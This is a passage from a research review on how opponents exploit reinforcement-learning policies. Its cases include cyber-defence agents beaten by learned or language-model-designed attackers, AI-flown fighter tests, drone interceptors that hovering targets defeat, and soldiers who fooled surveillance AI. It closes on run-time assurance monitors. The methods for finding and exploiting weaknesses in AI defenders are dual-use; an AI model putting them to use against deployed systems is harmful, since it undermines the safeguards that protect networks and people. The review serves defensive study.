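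In *SoK*, a survey of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in agents without such a rule. They trained blue agents against one or both of two scripted attackers in MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE 2.

| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
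| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The agents trained only against B-line lost more than five times as much to Meander. Training against both attackers narrowed this gap, but the resulting agents did worse against each attacker than the agents trained only against that attacker. Against the mixture, they did about as well as the agents trained only against B-line, since the 1.2-point difference is well within the uncertainty.

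The researchers also changed the order of play. MiniCAGE normally lets the blue agent act before the red agent at each step. Agents trained in that order scored −17.2, but their score fell to −72.7 when the red agent acted first. Agents trained with the red agent acting first lost much less when the order was reversed, falling from −15.8 to −21.0. Attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns, so an agent that depends on a fixed order has learned a feature of the simulator that will not help it elsewhere.

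### Attackers that learn

A scripted attacker doesn't look for a defender's weaknesses. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) therefore trains attacking agents against frozen copies of two defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP, in CAGE 2. In some tests, the attacker also has new ways to flood machines with traffic, which disrupts services and distracts the defender, or to break in by a stealthier method that monitoring detects only 10 per cent of the time.

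The simulator's standard reward gives an attacker little information about whether it is getting closer to the critical server. The researchers wrote a second reward by hand that gives the attacker points for completing each stage of an attack. They trained each attacker four times, kept the best version and tested it for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server.

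| Defender | Attacker's abilities | Scripted attackers | Learned attacker, standard reward | Learned attacker, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0% | 3% | 66% |
| CardiffUni | With flooding | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| CardiffUni | With stealth | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| CardiffUni | With both | 0% | 24% | 67% |
| KEEP | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP | With flooding | 0% | 0% | 43% |
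| KEEP | With stealth | 0% | 14% | 71% |
| KEEP | With both | 0% | 15% | 63% |

CardiffUni stopped both scripted attackers completely, yet a learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted the server two-thirds of the time. A tester who trained the attacker with only the standard reward would have measured a disruption rate of 3 per cent and might have concluded that the defender was safe. As with attacks on observations, the result depended heavily on how well the testers set up the attacker's training.

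KEEP prevented any disruption by attackers with the original abilities, although the learned attacker lowered KEEP's score to −42, from about −15 against the scripted ones. Four training runs produced no successful attack, but this doesn't prove that none exists. With stealth, the attacker succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Any defender that could detect so few break-ins would find an attacker harder to stop, so not all of this increase reflects a flaw in KEEP's policy.

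Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the learned attacker and the two scripts. The learned attacker's success rate fell to 8 per cent with stealth and to zero in the other three conditions. The retrained versions did only slightly worse than the original against the scripts, scoring −18 to −25 against B-line instead of −15.

The researchers did not train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so the results of 0 to 8 per cent show only that it learned to stop the attacker it had practised against. An attacker that adapts might still succeed. KataGo's first repair also stopped a known adversary, but only until that adversary trained further.

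### Attackers designed by language models

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design attackers for CAGE 4. One model summarizes the record of an earlier attack, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program. The program attacks a frozen defender for a whole episode without further help. Reinforcement learning on the results improves the second model, which has only 7 billion parameters. The system ran on three graphics processors.

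For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker against each defender. The table gives the defenders' scores, averaged over three runs of 500 episodes.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary learned attacker | Trident's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
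| Five agents trained with PPO | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident's attackers generally spent less effort exploring the network and more exploiting machines they already controlled. Training the small model that proposed strategies made a large difference against KEEP, which scored −499 when the model was untrained. The untrained model already lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −598.

The ordinary learned attacker did far less damage, and against one version of H-MARL it was weaker than the scripted attacker. But in CyberWheel, another network simulator, it did more damage than Trident's attacker. It cut the defender's reward from 4,575 to −66, while Trident's attacker cut it to 36.

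Rice and colleagues found that a severe attack on these defenders requires no learning. They changed the probabilities in the standard CAGE 4 script by hand, using the settings that Trident's planner can adjust. The new attacker gained control of machines faster and kept returning to those it held. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, almost as low as against Trident.

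A harsher attacker does more damage to any defender, so bad decisions do not explain all of these losses. But the audit's figures imply that a simple rule-based defender would score about −275 against the same attacker if it always knew which machines were compromised. No real defender has complete information, but losses of around 1,000 points were not inevitable against this attacker.

### What does a CAGE 4 score measure?

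Rice and colleagues created this attacker as part of an audit of CAGE 4. They reproduced the published scores of both standard defenders (−191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert) and then examined what made up those scores.

Each score includes a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's documentation leave out. The simulator deducts one point from the team for every order to restore a machine. If the agent is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator drops the order without reporting an error but still deducts the point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid wasted orders by checking whether an agent is busy, but the penalty still makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and 27 per cent of H-MARL Expert's. It also accounts for 40 points of the 51-point gap between their scores in the audit's paired test.

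When the auditors switched off H-MARL Expert's check, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions, but the score fell by 146 points, entirely because of penalties for orders that had no effect.

Chance also affects the scores, because the policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those that the policy uses, so running the same test twice gives different results. KEEP's own random choices account for 89 per cent of the variation in its score between episodes. When the auditors ran identical copies of KEEP on the same 100 networks, the copies' average scores differed by up to 14.9 points, and by up to 89.3 points against the harsher attacker.

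Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program and trained the agent three times with different random numbers. The three versions scored −190, −219 and −317, so one trained agent's score is weak evidence of how good its training method is.

These findings undermine conclusions that rest on small differences in score. The top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart, which is less than the gap between some identical copies of KEEP. H-MARL Expert scores higher than KEEP by more than chance would explain, but mainly because it restores fewer machines. ACDZero, a later agent that uses tree search, scored −150, compared with KEEP's published −194. This gap also exceeds the chance variation, but the ACDZero paper does not report how many machines each agent restored, so the hidden penalty for restoring machines might explain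 much of it. Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results, and none gave enough detail about the agents, random numbers, scoring and attacker to make its scores comparable with others.

KEEP's score fell by about 1,880 points against Trident's attacker, which is far too much for these problems to explain. The drop is some 20 times the largest chance difference in the audit. The hidden charge is also too small. Five agents that spend five steps on each restoration, and wait for each action to finish, can complete at most 500 restorations in 500 steps, so they would lose at most 500 points. Differences in training can't explain the drop either, because Masukawa and colleagues tested the same trained copy of KEEP against every attacker. They had trained that copy themselves, but the released version also collapsed against Rice and colleagues' attacker. KEEP's fall from −202 to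 −311 against the ordinary learned attacker is harder to interpret, since extra restorations could explain part of it.

Dropped orders don't affect the CAGE 2 results, because actions there finish in a single step. Potteiger and colleagues' success measure counts disruption of the server directly, so a penalty for restoring machines can't inflate it. CardiffUni's 1,982 per cent increase is also too large to be chance, but the percentage makes it sound worse than it was, because CardiffUni normally lost at most about 17 points per episode.

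Weak testing is common in the wider field too. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 kinds of methodological error, with two reviewers judging each paper. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Thirty-eight papers had no discussion of how results varied between training runs. Twenty-three did not account for changes in the environment that their task involved, most often because of an assumption that other actors, such as an attacker, would never change their behaviour. The review excluded systems with several learning agents, so its counts do not cover the CAGE 4 defenders.

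### Defending a network of a different shape

An ordinary neural network has a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If one input always describes the third machine in the list, renumbering the machines can make the policy useless, much as new addresses did for some agents in the NetSecGame test. KEEP avoids this by treating the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and connections as edges:

1. The first layer combines each machine's features with those of its neighbours, using the same parameters for every machine.
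2. The second layer repeats this, so each machine's description now includes information from up to two connections away.
3. The policy adds a summary of the whole network to each description.
4. It rates every available action on every machine and chooses among them according to these ratings.

A new machine adds ratings but no parameters, so the policy can handle it without retraining. In CAGE 2, renumbering all the machines changed the score of King and colleagues' flexible agents by less than 2 per cent. The score of a version with a fixed list of machines fell to −1,951, about as bad as choosing actions at random. Adding one machine had little effect on the flexible agents, but they had difficulty with eight additional office computers.

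King and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, each on a single random network, and tested them on 50 others. On a scale where 1 means that the attacker never compromised a machine, the agent trained on a network of 40 machines scored 0.996 on new networks of the same size. The best earlier method that doesn't process the graph directly scored 0.205. With 20 machines, the same design scored only 0.563. The researchers suggest that the larger network gave the agent more varied experience. If so, a policy that can take any network as input won't necessarily defend all of them well.

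*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA, a defence agent that condenses a network graph of any size into 70 numbers and chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then uses the alerts to pick the machine, so the policy has far fewer actions to learn about.

In CAGE 4, five separately trained TERLA agents scored −2,773, about the same as ordinary PPO agents, which scored −2,825. A single TERLA agent, copied to all five parts of the network, scored −2,048, still a loss about ten times as large as KEEP's. The single agent may have done better than the five because it had learned from all parts of the network, but Dudman and Bull report no repeated training runs that would rule out luck.

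A defender that can work on new networks may still do badly against a new attacker. KEEP can defend networks of many shapes, but its score fell to −2,084 against Trident.

### Training both sides

McFadden and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, either in turn or at the same time, and then testing the defenders against strategies they have not faced. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier work in which defenders trained with learning attackers greatly reduced the attackers' progress. But in the joint-training studies they review, the attackers always had the same set of possible actions.

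Real attackers gain new abilities, such as when someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. In KEEP, no attacker disrupted the server with the original actions, but a single new action let an attacker disrupt it in 71 per cent of time steps. Joint training would therefore have to include abilities that attackers don't yet have, and designers can include only those they think of. As in Go, a new attacker might still beat the resulting defender.

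Trident could make such training easier. Its servers run any attack program submitted to them and return the result. The Trident paper suggests using it to improve attackers and defenders together, but does not test whether this makes the defenders more robust.

### Choosing what to reward

Training against better opponents does not help if the reward encourages the wrong defence. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a policy that locks every account on the network, which could score well under a badly designed reward even though nobody could use the network. Designers therefore add penalties for interrupted services and costly actions, but a reward with many parts can be hard to learn from. According to Potteiger and colleagues, experiments by Bates and colleagues in 2023 showed that even the size and sign of the rewards affect how much training a CAGE 2 agent needs.

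In CAGE 4, all five blue agents receive the same reward, based on the state of the whole network, so an agent can lose points for events in another part of the network. Dudman and Bull trained TERLA on a simpler reward, in which each agent lost points only for the attacker's presence and unreliable services in its own part of the network. They also stopped sending observations to busy agents, because CAGE 4 silently drops orders and they did not want agents to learn from actions that never happened.

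These changes did not work on their own. Ordinary PPO agents trained with them scored −6,300 on the official measure, barely better than no defence. The simpler reward did not directly count whether users could reach the services they needed, and these agents restored machines and blocked traffic more often than those trained on the standard reward. TERLA can't block traffic, so it could not learn to overuse that action. Designers who simplify a reward by removing a penalty may therefore also have to remove the actions that the penalty was meant to discourage.

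### From simulator to working network

Hicks and colleagues drew on a workshop with 25 specialists to explain why a defender trained in simulation may fail on a real network. Part of this sim-to-real gap arises when simulated machines, users or attackers do not behave like real ones. Training against scripted attackers that are too simple or easy to notice produces brittle defenders. If the simulator has no realistic users, an agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop normal work.

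The rest of the gap comes from how designers turn network defence into a reinforcement-learning problem, and a more realistic simulator does not remove it. A single workstation can hold a terabyte of data, so designers must leave almost all of it out of the observation. They must also divide continuous activity into steps, although each machine runs hundreds of processes at once and messages can arrive late or out of order. Such choices can matter a lot, as the large effect of turn order in MiniCAGE shows.

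McFadden and colleagues measured how much training in a simplified environment weakens a different kind of security agent, one that tests websites for flaws. Agents trained only on sites that did not filter users' input found 89 per cent of the flaws in similar sites but 30 per cent in sites that did filter it, a gap that tests on unfiltered sites alone would not have revealed. Training on both kinds of site raised the second figure to just 41 per cent.

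Hicks and colleagues advise developers to start with a small version of the real problem and to check early that the simulator's observations, actions and rewards match what happens in real or emulated software. King and colleagues note that engineers would still have to translate a simulated defender's simple actions into working security rules. As a cautious next step, Dudman and Bull propose connecting TERLA to a real intrusion detection system on an emulated network and having it recommend actions to a human operator.

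## What have military flight and drone tests shown?

Researchers have tested learned policies outside simulation more extensively in aviation than in network defence. AI agents have flown fighter aircraft since 2022, and researchers have built small drones that chase or race opponents. The fighter tests are evidence that an agent trained in simulation can control a real jet, but they provide little information about how an opponent might defeat it. Researchers have described the small drones' failures more openly, and opponents caused some of those failures by doing very simple things.

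### Fighter aircraft under AI control

Much of the public record comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it in California with a safety pilot on board who can disengage the AI.

AI agents first flew the X-62A test aircraft in December 2022, over 12 flights, according to The Aviationist. Agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought beyond visual range, and agents from a separate programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, fought in close-range dogfights. All their opponents were computer-generated. In 2020, the DARPA programme had run a competition in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

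The table compares these flights with six later tests.

| Test | What was real | What was simulated | Who could take over | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Aircraft | Opponents and weapons | Safety pilot on board | Computer-generated aircraft |
| X-62A, 2023 | Aircraft and opponent | Weapons (these were mock dogfights) | Safety pilot on board | Crewed F-16 |
| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Aircraft, sensors and opponent | Weapons | Pilot in command | Crewed Gripen D |
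| X-62A, reported February 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Safety pilot on board | A missile, represented in some unstated way |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Aircraft, infrared sensor and target | Not stated | Safety pilot on board | T-38 training jet; not stated whether it tried to escape |
| VENOM F-16, reported July 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Pilot in the cockpit, with a switch | None described |
| Gripen E, reported November 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

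No published account describes an opponent who was free to search for the agent's weaknesses, for example by practising against a fixed copy of it.

DARPA's agents performed somewhat differently in real flight in 2022 than in simulation. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, which he thought normal for a first move to real flight. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences, so the size of the sim-to-real gap is unknown.

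In 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, according to the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). In those attacks, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. The article gives neither the number of dogfights nor their winners.

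The missile-evasion results come only from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The company says it trained the agent within hours on billions of simulated missions, and that students at the Test Pilot School then flew it through more than 100 test points. After the flights, engineers adjusted the simulation to match how the agent had behaved in the air. Lockheed Martin describes the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer", but its announcement includes no success rate. The Aviationist also found the announcement unclear about how training and flights alternated.

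In April 2026, an agent intercepted a T-38 jet using an infrared pod that tracked the jet's heat, flying the X-62A into position for an attack. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, which draws on announcements by the Air Force and the manufacturer. Earlier agents had usually received simulated target data, which are much cleaner than a real sensor's output. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that engineers simulate inputs to test one part of a system at a time, so the earlier simulated targets were a normal step in development.

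Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many attempts failed, if any, or whether the T-38 tried to evade. Intercepting a target that holds its course tests the sensor and the flight controls, but not whether the agent can cope with flares, sudden turns or a second aircraft that draws it away.

VENOM, a programme of the Air Force and DARPA, moves this work from a single experimental aircraft to ordinary F-16s. Engineers add a kit that lets an AI agent operate the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement (2026) presents the first flights as progress in test equipment and gives no combat results. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI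 performs and how far people can trust it in war.

### Saab's Gripen trials

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown AI agents in the Gripen E, a fighter already in production. The first was Centaur, from the German company Helsing, which flew three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third flight, it manoeuvred the Gripen E against a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range and cued the Gripen E's pilot to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). A Saab test pilot said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent, but the report has no win rates.

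According to GovConExec, Helsing says it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning on more than 500,000 hours of flight experience. Nearly all of those hours must have been simulated.

In November 2026 Saab announced that its own agents had also flown the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range trials. The published information comes from the company. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents use various AI techniques and trained for millions of simulated flight hours, but does not identify the opponent or explain who could take control. Saab says the capability has been validated in real flight. It plans to test a wider range of scenarios, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company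 expects operational testing or use within months.

Peter Nilsson, who leads Saab's advanced programmes, said the harder question was how to turn the flights into a dependable capability that keeps learning and stays relevant over time, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*.

### Why a good flight record doesn't measure exploitability

A few dozen flights can reveal gross failures, but they are weak evidence even about ordinary reliability. If a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 test flights that Kohler counts, and no safety pilot had intervened, the record would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an agent that needs intervention on 13 per cent of flights. The engineers actually changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the record covers many versions of the system.

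Exploitability is even harder to measure, because it depends on how the agent does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Ordinary tests are bad at finding that opponent, as the simulated humanoid's rare falls showed. Training the second Go adversary took about a million games. Nobody can fly that many sorties, but an attacker with a copy of the agent and a good simulator could run that many engagements, then try the best strategy in real flight.

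Human opponents sometimes find a weakness after only a few matches, as MaNa did in StarCraft. Repeated fights against pilots who could study the agent and try anything within the safety rules would therefore help show whether it has such weaknesses. The US and Swedish programmes may have run such tests, or trained adversaries in simulation, without publishing the results. The computer-generated opponents of 2022 included "red-team" agents, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone trained them to exploit the agents they faced.

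The flights also do not show how well an agent would perform in another aircraft. In the BVR Sim experiment, a policy trained in a simulated F-16 won no engagements in an F-22 with the wrong controller settings.

### A drone interceptor that hovering targets defeat

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained one small drone to catch another in a net. Both drones had four rotors and the same abilities. Separate policies controlled the pursuer and the target, and they learned at the same time by competing in a simulator. The pursuer earned a reward for a catch, and the target lost the same amount. Each also received a penalty for crashing or leaving the arena.

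The pursuer first learned to catch a clumsy target. The target then learned to escape, and catches became rare until the pursuer found a new approach. This cycle repeated during training. After about an hour and a half on one computer, both policies had nearly stopped improving, which the researchers took as a sign that the policies were close to an equilibrium.

The researchers then tested the learned pursuer and two conventional guidance rules against three kinds of target. The rules were pure pursuit, which flies straight at the target's current position, and a version of proportional navigation adapted for drones, which turns the pursuer according to how fast the direction to the target is changing. One target hovered, another followed a rule that pushed it away from the pursuer and the walls, and the third used the learned policy. Each figure is the share of 10,000 simulated episodes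 in which the pursuer caught the target within 10 seconds.

| Pursuer | Large arena: hovering target | Large arena: rule-based target | Large arena: learned target | Small arena: hovering target | Small arena: rule-based target | Small arena: learned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% |
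| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

The learned pursuer did best of the three against the learned target in both arenas. But in the large arena (40 by 40 metres), it caught only a fifth of stationary targets, while pursuers following simple rules caught almost all. In these episodes it usually ran out of time and rarely crashed.

Gavin and colleagues think the pursuer rarely encountered a stationary target in training, because its opponent was always trying to escape. The policy also receives only current positions and speeds, with no history, so it cannot detect that a target has been still for some time and may act as if the target could dart away at any moment. In the small arena, the walls restricted the target's movement, so the pursuer probably had more practice against slow targets.

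A target in the large arena could therefore escape far more often by hovering than by using the evasive policy trained against this pursuer. At an equilibrium, the target could not improve its results by switching like this, so the two policies were probably further from equilibrium than their learning curves suggested. An attacker could find this weakness without machine learning, since anyone who watched the pursuer for a while might think of hovering.

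The researchers also saw agents respond badly or crash when an opponent flew erratically. Each policy had trained only against the latest version of its opponent, so it could forget how to handle earlier ones. The researchers suggest training against more varied opponents, as in the population methods used for StarCraft.

In the study's limited flight test, a real pursuer chased a simulated target in an indoor arena and caught it seven times in 28 seconds without crashing. Cameras around the room measured the pursuer's position 200 times a second. An interceptor outdoors would have to find and track the target with its own sensors. The study did not address this problem.

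### What went wrong outdoors

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, tackled that problem with a propeller-driven model aircraft weighing about 3 kilograms. They wanted a cheap defence against long-range attack drones. A camera in the nose looks for the target, and a filter combines successive sightings into an estimate of its position and speed. A neural network turns this estimate, together with data about the aircraft's own motion, into commands for the throttle and control surfaces.

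The policy trained in a simulator on tasks that became harder in stages. By the end, the aircraft's physical properties varied by up to 30 per cent, and the simulated camera was noisy and often lost the target for a time.

Several failures came from differences between training and flight that domain randomization of the aircraft had not covered:

- The policy had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the onboard software supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second. Matching the two rates was one of the researchers' main lessons.
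- An early version also received the time since the start of the engagement. In flight, the software ran continuously while an operator switched its authority on and off, so this number grew far beyond anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input.
- The simulated camera missed targets but never reported false ones. On the first attempt against a real target, the system chased a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators had also taken for the target.

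A programming mistake in the simulator made turning about twice as hard as it should have been, and the researchers found it only after the flights. The policy had still learned to intercept, perhaps because it had trained on many versions of the aircraft.

The researchers tested perception and control separately before combining them. The policy first flew at virtual targets, which the software added to the camera's data.

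| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 1 turned away |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 2 near misses, 2 abandoned |
| Real aircraft, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 | 3 failures, including the false target |

In the two abandoned attempts, the filter probably produced estimates far outside the range of the training data. The policy then steered away from the target.

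The real target's human pilot reacted to the interceptor and tried to avoid it, but there were only six attempts. The operators switched off the policy at close range to prevent a collision. In training, an interception meant coming within 3 metres of the target. From video of the three successes, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, and thought the interceptor probably came closer in the last two than the images suggested. They could not check these estimates because the target's flight recorder had failed.

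The prototype was also much slower than the attack drones it is meant to stop. Its top speed was about 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), while theirs can exceed 250 kilometres per hour. In simulation, even steady targets at 20 metres per second were faster than those in the policy's training. The policy intercepted 70.2 per cent of them, compared with 91.8 per cent for pure pursuit, but the learned policy did better than either conventional rule against targets that accelerated. Like the net-carrying drone, it handled difficult behaviour included in its training better than simpler behaviour that was not.

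### Racing against an opponent

Competition in training can also help a policy transfer from simulation to real drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained policies for 32-gram racing drones. They trained two drones together, rewarding each mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of the other, with small penalties for crashes and violent commands. The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards it continuously for progress towards the next gate.

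The researchers compared a policy trained alone with a competitive policy in three real races on a figure-of-eight track. Both used the same simulator, randomization and kind of drone. The real and simulated speeds differed by 0.76 metres per second for the policy trained alone and by 0.43 for the competitive policy. The researchers report that this gap was 44.7 per cent smaller for the competitive policy, though the rounded figures give about 43 per cent. The competitive policy also crashed less often.

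The two methods also used different rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competition. The researchers suspect that an opponent acts as a kind of domain randomization by constantly forcing the policy into new situations, but they leave the question for later work.

The competitive policy was robust to real-world conditions but not to unfamiliar opponents. One rival, trained with rewards for both progress and overtaking, flew badly on the real track and won none of its races. Yet all three of its races against the competitive policy ended with both drones crashing. The competitive policy had been clearly ahead in two of them, and in the third both drones rushed for the same gate at the start.

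This resembles the contests between simulated humanoids, in which a robot lying on the ground made a better runner fall over. Nobody had trained the racing drone's weak rival to cause crashes, so an opponent trained to do so might do more damage. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that a policy's performance against new opponents is hard to predict, and suggest varying the training more and adapting the policy during the race.

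### What contested operations add

In war, an opponent can attack the signals and information a policy depends on, as well as the aircraft. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that US forces should expect poor connectivity, or none, in most future operations because opponents will use jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons to cut it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, published the report with support from companies including the defence contractor Leidos, but says it kept control of the conclusions.

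An opponent can cause distribution shift through electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, and can switch it on and off. The shift may also be partial. If a system receives its data by radio, an opponent could jam only some of the messages to deliberately create the kind of data-rate mismatch that caused problems for the fixed-wing interceptor.

A lost link can also deprive an agent of information from elsewhere, such as a target's position from a distant radar aircraft. In some of the 2025 Gripen flights, testers switched off command-and-control data to see how Centaur would perform without it, but TWZ does not report the result. Losing the link can also remove human supervision. In the crewed fighter tests, the person who could take over sat in the aircraft. The operators of the fixed-wing interceptor were on the ground, and jamming could have prevented them from switching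 off the policy. If an operator cannot reach an uncrewed aircraft, any override system must be on board.

Training can prepare a policy for some gaps in its data. The fixed-wing interceptor had been trained with long gaps, so it kept flying smoothly when its camera had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds. But this happened on the attempt against the false target, so the same training kept it chasing something that was not there. A policy that ignores brief losses of data will also be slower to abandon a decoy.

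Decoys and camouflage can confuse recognition software without any electronics. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The system had not learned to recognize people who moved like that. In Ukraine in mid-2022, Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones.

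These were recognition systems, not learned control policies, but a policy that relies on such a system inherits its mistakes. These cases also support the finding of Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that many technical attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are impractical. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the system, or ways of delivering the attack, that an opponent would not have. Ordinary deception can be cheaper and is often more effective. Laboratory attacks that alter every pixel may therefore be a poor guide to the first threats a drone will face.

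### How fast can the defender adapt?

In the Ukrainian case, soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the software on new images and restored its performance within days. In a NATO exercise that West and colleagues describe, jamming disabled the main radio links of a group of robotic vehicles. Technicians worked overnight to install radios on other frequencies and an optical link, and the vehicles were ready for the next day's mission.

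West and colleagues want armed forces to be able to make such changes within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. They consider adaptation during a fight unrealistic with current technology, so a policy would stay fixed during each engagement and change only between them. Fast updates give an opponent less time to exploit any one weakness. However, they warn that improvised updates may skip quality checks and leave vehicles with incompatible versions. Military test rules have to allow fast updates without letting an undetected fault reach every vehicle at once.

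### Autonomy when links fail, and the case for narrow uses

The main military argument for autonomy is that a machine that depends on its operator becomes useless when the link fails. Daniels gives the example of a system that keeps tracking a target after it loses contact. The same reasoning applies to defence, since jamming the control link will not stop an attacking drone that needs no operator. Gavin and colleagues give this as a reason to catch such drones physically. (Spoofing can still mislead an autonomous drone if it navigates by satellite.)

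Daniels also warns that the technology is advancing faster than the rules, tests and training that would let troops rely on it, and he expects opponents to exploit the gap. Among other things, he recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions that were not in its training, with people assigned to attack it.

Another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), gives reasons to start small. It considered reinforcement learning for commanding large operations, where many steps lead to a few important decisions. It found that the US Department of Defense lacks specialists and struggles to keep them because other employers compete for them. Larger tasks also need more training data, possibly more than the department can supply. Commanders are also reluctant to trust decisions that they find unintuitive and cannot check.

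Larger tasks also make it harder to build a simulator and to specify exactly what the system should learn. Bunch and colleagues found proposed solutions to many of the individual technical problems, but none that dealt with all those likely to arise in a broad military use. They recommend starting with narrower tasks, which carry less risk and can provide experience for larger ones.

This advice is compatible with the case for autonomy, because the task that has to continue without a link can be small. With the fixed-wing interceptor, for example, people choose the target and point the aircraft at it, and the policy controls only the final approach. A narrow task is easier to simulate and test, and operators can more easily tell when something has gone wrong. But a policy for a narrow task can still fail against an opponent. One policy was trained in under two hours to catch a single drone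 in an empty arena, but a target could usually escape by staying still.

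## Can safeguards that run alongside a policy keep it safe?

A policy that opponents can exploit may still be usable if a second system limits the harm from its mistakes. In *run-time assurance*, engineers leave the policy unchanged and add a much simpler system that monitors it in use and overrides unsafe actions. They then have to prove only that the simpler system works. Such a system has saved a dozen fighter aircraft from crashing, but an adversary can attack the assumptions behind the proof.

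### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The policy, or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a trusted *backup controller* could still keep the system safe if the action went ahead.
3. If so, the action goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over, or the system substitutes a safe action close to the proposed one.
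5. The policy regains control once the system is safe again.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. A car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but its brakes can't stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the *safe set* as the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the system inside that set.

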